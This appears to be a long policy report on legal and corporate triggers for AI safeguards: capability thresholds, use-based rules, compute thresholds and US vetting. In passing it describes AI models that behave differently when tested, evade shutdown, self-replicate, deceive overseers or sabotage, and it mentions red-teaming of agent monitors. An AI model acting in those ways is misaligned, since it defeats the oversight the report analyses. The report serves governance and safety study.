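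Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do, before they have done any harm. It also objects that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. The objection about harm is weak, because the law already punishes people for possessing explosives without a licence even if they have harmed no one, and few people object to that. If the growth argument is right, a ban that waits for harm could also come too late.

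The objection about existing AI is much stronger. A supporter could answer that to "automate" research means to do all of it, which current systems cannot, and a court might agree. But that answer would not work for the other wording, to "greatly accelerate" research. A supporter could also say that the sponsors want to stop today's most advanced systems, but Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. If the best current models already have a banned trait, the proposed department would have few advanced systems left to charter.

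Laws on explosives name substances that a laboratory can identify, but people disagree about what counts as deception by a machine. This vagueness is more serious than it would be in voluntary principles, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Testing could also become legally risky, since finding one of the traits in a trained model would show that the company already possessed a prohibited system. Companies might then test less thoroughly. They would have less reason to avoid testing if finding a trait led to a requirement for better safeguards instead of a ban.

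The bill won endorsements from several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who share the sponsors' worries also opposed it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Part of the difficulty is that a national ban doesn't stop copies from spreading from other countries, so the bill would also direct the new department to pursue international agreements.

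### A narrower ban, or a measurement first

In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, a day after METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Casar then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority for the next Congress, and that Republicans might support it.

A narrower bill would avoid arguments about poker programs, but it would still need a definition. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which according to Reason uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. If the definition covered only a system that designs, trains and releases its successor without a person's approval at any stage, the ban would be close to the Beijing red line and would probably affect no one's current business. If it covered researchers who use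 AI to write the code that trains the next model, the ban would disrupt ordinary work at every major AI company.

Other members of Congress want to measure self-improvement first. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the federal standards agency, NIST, track how far AI is improving itself. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would not stop self-improvement by itself, but it could allow a later law to specify a rate instead of saying "rapidly", provided the measurements are available before rapid self-improvement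 begins.

The Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would fund methods to detect and prevent self-replication, "self-awareness" and "ambition" in AI. Self-replication is far easier to observe than the other two because it produces a second running copy. A Senate bill of September 2025, S. 2938 (text on Congress.wiki), would have a federal testing programme report on self-replication among other behaviours. The programme would also consider what the government should do if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, including nationalisation.

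## The view that tested dangerous capabilities should trigger safeguards

A frontier safety policy lets a company build and sell an AI system with a dangerous trait if its safeguards are strong enough for what the system can do, whereas the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw the same system for having that trait. Under the policy, the company has to work out beforehand which capabilities matter, how to test for them and which safeguards each one requires. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government, among others.

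### Nine dangerous capabilities

Most of the abilities in the first policies had already appeared together in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023). The paper listed nine abilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Five are fairly direct means of doing harm: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy and acquiring weapons. The other four make a system more effective or harder to control: long-range planning, building AI systems, knowing whether it is in a test or in real use ("situational awareness"), and "self-proliferation", which is close to autonomous replication.

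The 21 co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which published the first three policies over the following year. All three companies used cyberattack, weapons and self-proliferation capabilities as triggers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added AI development, and OpenAI also added persuasion. None set a separate threshold for planning or situational awareness, perhaps because these abilities do harm mainly in combination with others.

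Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, since a model may be able to write a destructive computer virus and still refuse every request for one. But tendencies are harder to test, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it has a real chance to gain influence or avoid a shutdown. Their rule of thumb avoids this problem by having developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals on its own.

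### Working back from a harm

To decide how much of a dangerous ability, such as cyberattack, is too much, companies start from a harm and work backwards. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Researchers study the ways a model could cause severe harm and identify the minimum ability it would need to play a part. The company then tests models often enough to get some warning before they reach that level, and applies safeguards once a model reaches the warning threshold in these tests.

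A small criminal group that wanted to black out a region and demand a ransom would have to get into the power company's network, reach the systems that control the grid, stay hidden, and cause damage that engineers couldn't quickly reverse. The group would have a motive and some money, and could already write a convincing email, but it would lack the expertise for the later stages, which few people have.

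The next step is to exclude whatever the group could do without AI. A model that translates the ransom note does little to help the group cause a blackout, and OpenAI's first policy put such help at its lowest level of risk. A model that could guide the group through the stages it can't manage would make the attack possible. Google DeepMind's first policy set a threshold for this, which a model would reach by "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks".

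If the criminals need help with three stages of an attack and the model is useless at one of them, the attack fails unless they find that help elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user or a hired worker can sometimes supply an ability that the model lacks. A threshold therefore depends on a guess about who the attackers are and what they can afford. Magic, a company that develops coding models, included cost explicitly in its threshold. According to METR, one of its conditions is that the model makes breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert.

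To test for the missing expertise, the developer could build a practice network and recruit 40 people about as skilled as the criminals. Half would work with the model and half without it. If one of the 20 people without the model succeeds and eight of the 20 with it do, the model is probably supplying what the criminals lack. The testers should use a version that doesn't refuse requests, since they want to know what the model can do without safeguards.

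If tests show that the model has reached the capability threshold, the developer needs two kinds of safeguard. Filters, monitoring and customer checks make it harder for criminals to misuse the model as ordinary users. Security keeps them from stealing the model's weights, which matters because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

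Companies also need a way to decide which paths deserve this work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path to the harm.
- A test can track the ability closely.
- The harm is severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome was out of reach with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

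A long blackout across several regions might meet all five, but a slow decline in the quality of public debate probably wouldn't, because it is hard to trace to one model's abilities and people would have time to respond. Shevlane and colleagues similarly left such "structural" risks out of their scheme because these risks depend heavily on things outside the model. The method suits sudden disasters much better than gradual ones, even where gradual ones might do as much damage.

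### How much margin is enough

A developer that tests only occasionally could train a model past the dangerous level between two tests. Anthropic (2023) chose to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a test threshold set a factor of six below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the threshold at one test and has almost four times the effective compute by the next, which leaves it only a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the dangerous level.

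In its first policy, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and promised an adequate safety margin without giving a figure. To cover the growth between tests, that margin would have to be more than sixfold. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, so it could use a smaller margin.

This view assumes that testers can tell how far a score is from the dangerous level. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

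More frequent testing would not solve a further problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. A pass shows that the model can do the task, but a fail may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. The criminals in the example could take as long as they liked to find such a technique.

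Anthropic tried to allow for capabilities that tests miss by counting anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its original training. The rule is sensible, but testers can only try the techniques they know about, so safeguards have to cover more than the tests have shown, by an unknown amount.

### The first three policies

All three companies have since replaced their first versions. Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the last.

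| Level | What the model can do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly nothing catastrophic, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of use; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for ASL-3 abilities |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomous abilities | Security that non-state attackers would probably fail to break; no release until experts have tried hard to misuse the model and failed |
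| ASL-4 | Left undefined; an early guess was a model that could copy itself and evade shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it | Left undefined; probably security against governments |

Anthropic left the top level undefined because it expected any definition written in 2023 to become outdated. It committed to writing one before it trained an ASL-3 model. Strictly speaking, the levels are sets of protections, though people often speak of "an ASL-3 model".

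OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four areas: cyberattack, weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every area, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower. OpenAI described the four areas as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine.

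Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biological attack, cyberattack and AI research. All three companies had a trigger for self-replication.

| First version | Replication trigger | When to test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | ASL-3 security before any more training |
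| OpenAI, December 2023 | "can profitably survive and replicate in the wild" | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough in methods | Safeguards that bring the rating down from critical before abilities advance further |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents" | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning | A response plan, with release or development on hold if safeguards are not ready |

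A model would probably have met Anthropic's trigger first, because it could do so on practice tasks with nobody trying to stop it, while the other two triggers describe the full ability. OpenAI also had lower levels for autonomy. A model that could rent a server or complete an online freelance job might rate as medium, but OpenAI could release a medium model without reducing its rating.

The companies also had different paths to harm in mind. Anthropic worried that a self-replicating model could cause a catastrophe even if nobody intended one. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework treated autonomy as something that people might misuse, and left AI systems that act against people for a later version. OpenAI cited both malicious users and the difficulty of controlling a model that had escaped. The difference affects the choice of safeguards, because closing a customer's account can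 stop a malicious user but not a model that copies itself off the developer's computers.

### What twelve companies chose

By December 2025 METR had twelve policies to compare. Its list of the dangers that each one covers gives these totals:

| Danger | Policies out of 12 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 10 | All except Naver and Cohere, though Cohere's covers malware |
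| Automated AI research | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Loss of control or misaligned goals | 3 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | Magic |

All three of the first policies included self-replication, but it later became the least common capability on the list. OpenAI still names it as a subject for research. Nearly all policies include weapons and cyberattack, where a person does the harm with AI's help.

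A company's policy can address a danger without setting a capability threshold for it. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, and Anthropic's policy at the time listed cyberattacks as a risk to investigate before setting one. xAI has numerical thresholds, but the main ones measure how a model behaves. For example, xAI accepts a model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A much more knowledgeable model that refused just as often would still pass, so the threshold is useful for checking a safeguard but can't show when a model needs a stronger one.

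Thresholds for the same danger can use different baselines. Both OpenAI and Amazon ask whether a model would help a non-expert produce a biological weapon, but OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares it with other publicly available research or tools. If a rival released a free model that could coach a beginner, an equally capable Amazon model might add nothing to what was already public, so Amazon could argue that it was under the threshold. The same model would be over OpenAI's threshold. Under Amazon's baseline, each dangerous release would make the next one easier to justify. Anthropic saw this problem in 2023 and excluded other companies' language models from its baseline, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom".

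### The case for thresholds

The best argument for this approach is that it reserves burdensome duties for models that need them. A company with a chess program has nothing to do, and one with a weak chatbot only has to test it. Duties can be narrow even for a dangerous model. OpenAI kept its risk areas separate partly so that it could address one danger without taking broader, more disruptive measures. If a model crosses a biology threshold, its developer can filter biology questions strictly and still let people use it for their tax returns. Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that strong safeguards may slow innovation and reduce access, which is a good reason not to put them on every model.

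Thresholds also give developers time to prepare. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting and forecast that the next model will reach the critical level for cyberattack within six months. The company starts work on defences at once and does not continue training until they are in place. Without a threshold, there would have been no agreed point at which anyone had to act on the forecast. A threshold also gives the company a commercial reason to finish its safeguards, because it can't release the model and earn money from it until they are ready.

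These advantages depend on good tests. Painter, METR's policy director, says in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that setting thresholds for security requirements is a common answer when people ask what dangerous-capability tests are for. But the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warns that such tests are not on track to play the role people expect. If a test misses a model's dangerous ability, a policy that puts duties only on models found to be dangerous will exempt that model.

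### The developer as judge

The main objection is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, while also wanting to sell the model. The first policies did little to stop that interest from affecting decisions.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company would use a pause in training to check whether the warning test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic could write new tests, update the policy with its board's approval, and resume training. This is reasonable when a test is too cautious, but an executive impatient to end the pause would also try this clause first.

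At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leadership made the decisions. The leadership also appointed the group's members. The framework stated that the group could not block a decision, although the board could reverse one. Google DeepMind had defined levels of security and of protection against misuse, but in 2024 it had not yet matched them to its thresholds, so it would decide what a threshold required after a model had triggered the warning.

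The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the framework existed but thought its "critical" thresholds and its "high" threshold for autonomy were too high. He also thought the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and didn't game the measurements. Shevlane and colleagues had raised a similar worry, comparing a developer that trains a model to pass outside audits with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

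Even an honest judge may have little evidence for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

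Developers can reply that nobody else can do the testing. Shevlane and colleagues agree that there is no substitute for a company's own tests, because its staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. This is a strong argument for letting developers run tests, but a weaker one for letting them judge the results, since an outside expert can read a test report, ask for the data and disagree.

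The better reply is that outsiders now do some of the judging. OpenAI promised independent audits in 2023, though its own example made them depend on finding "qualified and effective auditors". By 2026 Anthropic had at least one outside reviewer, METR, which published reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and of its account of the risks from automated AI research. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

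Finding new vulnerabilities is good evidence that a review was more than a formality. But reviewers still need the company's cooperation. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It relies on companies for access to their models and credit to run them, so a company that disliked a review could make the next one harder.

Developers also argue that a company can't quietly ignore a threshold it has published. METR found accountability measures of some kind in all twelve policies. Anthropic's policy, for instance, let staff report possible breaches anonymously and barred agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

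These checks apply mainly to the test and the conclusion drawn from it, while the developer still sets the threshold. A reviewer could confirm that Amazon had measured a model correctly against Amazon's baseline, but could not make the company adopt OpenAI's. Shevlane and colleagues expected governments to take on more of this work eventually, requiring outside audits and perhaps a regulator's approval before a risky training run.

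## The view that use or computing power is a better trigger than capability

A capability threshold depends heavily on the judgment of whoever runs the test and interprets the result. Some regulators have therefore preferred triggers that an outsider can check without assessing what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases obligations on what an AI system is used for and how much computation went into training it.

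### Principles with no trigger

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019) published ethics guidelines that call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. These requirements apply to every AI system from the start, so the guidelines don't name a capability that triggers them. How much an organisation has to do depends on the setting. The group's example was that a system that recommends music doesn't raise the same concerns as one that proposes critical medical treatments.

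The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, took the same approach in the AI principles it adopted a month later. It asks everyone who builds or runs an AI system to manage risks in a way that suits their role and the context. Under its definition, AI systems vary in autonomy, but the principles place no extra duties on more autonomous systems.

The European experts' *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) did consider more speculative possibilities, including conscious machines and general AI that improves itself without supervision, and recorded that members disagreed about such long-term concerns. The final version reduced these examples to a footnote, which added that many people thought them unrealistic. The sceptics could still have accepted a conditional duty, as the Carnegie Endowment later suggested, but the group was writing practical advice for organisations that already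 used AI.

### Duties that come with a job

The AI Act made the setting in which a system is used a legal trigger. *Annex III* of the Act lists uses in eight areas, and *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system counts as high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose in one of those areas. In employment, the list covers software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. In policing, it covers software that assesses how likely someone is to offend, judges the reliability of evidence or serves as a lie detector. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it.

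Suppose a bakery chain trains a small model on old job applications and uses it to rank candidates for counter work. The model is high-risk, even though it can do nothing else. If the chain also uses one of the world's most capable chatbots to write bread advertisements, that use is not high-risk. But if a manager starts ranking candidates with the chatbot, the chain may take on a supplier's duties, because it has given a general system a high-risk purpose.

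The chain couldn't avoid these duties by having the manager approve each ranking. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission also says that a service matching jobseekers with vacancies can't use the Act's exceptions for minor tasks, because the service's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

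### The case for use, and its limits

The best argument for a use-based trigger is that the same ability can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A face-recognition program might wrongly match one stranger in a thousand. On a phone, that error rate gives a thief a one-in-a-thousand chance of unlocking the screen. If police use the program to look for one wanted person among 50,000 railway passengers, it will flag about 50 innocent people. A capability test would give the program the same score in both settings. Annex III distinguishes the two uses by listing remote identification and exempting systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

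A regulator also doesn't need to predict what next year's models will do to find out how an employer shortlists candidates. Nor does the trigger go out of date when the technology changes. The Commission proposed the list in 2021 with specialised software in mind, and it covers a language model that does the same job. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that supporters also argue that regulating uses lets developers experiment without first getting a licence.

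But the list in Annex III covers systems by what they are "intended to be used" for, and the most alarming uses are ones that nobody declares. It covers safety software for an electricity grid, but not a general model that helps criminals attack one. It also barely covers a model that copies itself off its developer's computers, since nobody intends that. And thousands of businesses may build on one general model, each responsible for its own use, although only the developer can fix a fault in the model itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the EU "scrambled" to amend its draft Act to deal with generative models.

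The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and moved them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. An employer can already tell whether its hiring software is high-risk, but the main duties don't yet apply.

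### How to estimate training compute

For general-purpose models, the Act relies mainly on compute. The unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common estimate for a language model is:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

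Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations*

Meta gives the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ that American rules have used. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³, or about a thirtieth of the EU threshold.

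The formula covers only the main training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, says the total should also include fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Two developers with identical main runs could therefore have different totals.

### What the compute thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
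|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Notify the EU, evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, protect it from theft | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
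| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 adds a test of company size to its compute threshold. Developers above the threshold must publish a safety framework only if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Biden signed the 2023 order on 30 October, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

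*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The trigger is therefore still capability, and compute is a convenient way to estimate whether a model has it.

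A compute threshold is convenient because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, gives this as a reason for early notice, since companies have to allocate their computers in advance. They must notify the EU within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. *Recital 114* calls for model evaluations, particularly before the first release. A capability test can't give as much warning because it can't be run until there is a model to test.

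Compute is also a reasonable proxy for capability. *AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, treats growth in compute as the fundamental cause of progress in AI, though it gives some credit to better methods and data. A compute trigger also burdened few companies at first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pointed out that only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

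### Where autonomy and self-replication remain

The laws with compute thresholds still mention the older capabilities, mostly as things to examine once a model is covered for another reason.

- **EU AI Act, recital 110.** The European Commission's *Recital 110* includes models "making copies of themselves" or training other models in a list of risks that deserve attention. It also says that a model's level of autonomy influences risk.
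- **EU AI Act, Annex XIII.** *Annex XIII* gives the criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold. They include its "level of autonomy and scalability", alongside plainer facts such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
- **The EU code of practice.** The safety chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers to consider whether a model can operate autonomously, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.
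- **The 2023 US order.** Developers above the compute threshold had to report any tests they had run on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The order's definition of a powerful model also mentioned evading human control through deception.

Annex XIII comes closest to making autonomy a trigger. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" when it designates a model. But neither the annex nor the Commission specifies how much autonomy is enough, so a developer can't calculate whether its model has crossed the line, as it can with the training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

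### Smaller models catching up

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate guide to ability as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ a little over two years later. Developers who reach it then could be using a tenth of the compute set by the American thresholds.

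More recent figures mostly measure the price of running a model, which is a less direct guide to training compute. Epoch AI (September 2026), in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, about 0.04 cents. Cheaper chips or lower profit margins can cause part of such a fall, but neither reduces the number of operations in training. The rate also varies widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

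Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. Models that fit on such a card are small, so training them usually takes far less compute. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models, but even with a lag of two years, an ability could spread to models well below the compute threshold soon after regulators first saw it in models above it.

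Training after the main run can add a lot of ability for little compute. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the earlier model's training, about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training for reasoning at about $294,000, compared with more than $5 million for the earlier model. Both the EU and California count this later training towards the total, but such a small amount makes little difference.

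*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines four ways to gain capability without a matching rise in training compute. A developer can fine-tune a model, reuse an existing one, expand a small model into a larger one, or let a finished model use more computation on each answer. The New York legislature addressed a related method, distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

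### Whether a rough filter is good enough

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in general in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and gave examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the older Falcon 180B. Falcon is about 22 times larger, but Meta trained its model on far more text, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train. The example is still evidence against a fixed threshold, but weaker evidence than the difference in size suggests.

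Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and to choose safeguards based on other evidence. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has only had to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork.

This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, but a weaker one to the complaint that they miss dangerous models, because nobody has to test a model below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps, but someone first has to notice that a model deserves attention.

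The filter may also catch too many models to be useful. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶, which could strain regulators. Raising the threshold would reduce the number but let through more of the efficient models that worry Hooker. A rule could instead cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which the paper forecast would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But under that rule, a model that can help make a weapon could fall below the threshold because a competitor trained a bigger one, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

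Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than regulate particular models or uses. Revenue and research spending are easy to audit, and a company can't avoid the rules by training a model just under the threshold. A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to ArcaMax. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a House bill from July, the original FRONTIER Act, that also varied its duties by the developer's size. Rules based on company size can miss a small company with a dangerous model, and this problem grows as training gets cheaper.

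### American vetting without a published threshold

In 2026 the US government returned to capability as a trigger and kept the threshold secret. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

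Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to a report from Amazon about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and said that it was not based on formal testing or "agreed-upon thresholds". The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, until the administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticises the administration, but the events support its conclusion, because a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best products has good reason to agree to a request.

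The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public didn't know. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* had warned clients that developers might not know what would make a model covered.

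The government can publish what its tests cover and the passing score while keeping the questions secret. There is a case for that secrecy, since published questions would show attackers which skills the government fears and let developers train their models on the answers. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An open model with the same cyber abilities as Mythos would fall outside the review, even though it would be harder to withdraw.

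Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should serve only as a first screen. The government would also need tests for dangerous capabilities, checks on later training, incident reports and the power to update its criteria.

### Three proposals in Congress

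By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three ways to give federal review a legal basis. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the superintelligence ban bill, they would let developers keep building advanced AI under supervision.

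| Proposal | Who would test | Standards and release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

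The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before companies use models internally. This matters for automated AI research, because a model could speed up its developer's work for months before any customer saw it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require limits on how fast a company's models gain abilities, or on the "inputs" to their development. Compute is an obvious input to limit. Unlike a reporting threshold such as 10²⁶, a limit on compute could require a developer to stop training.

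Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but see its timing as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If training kept getting more efficient at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, developers could by then match today's models with about a fifth of the compute.

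## Why the named capabilities changed

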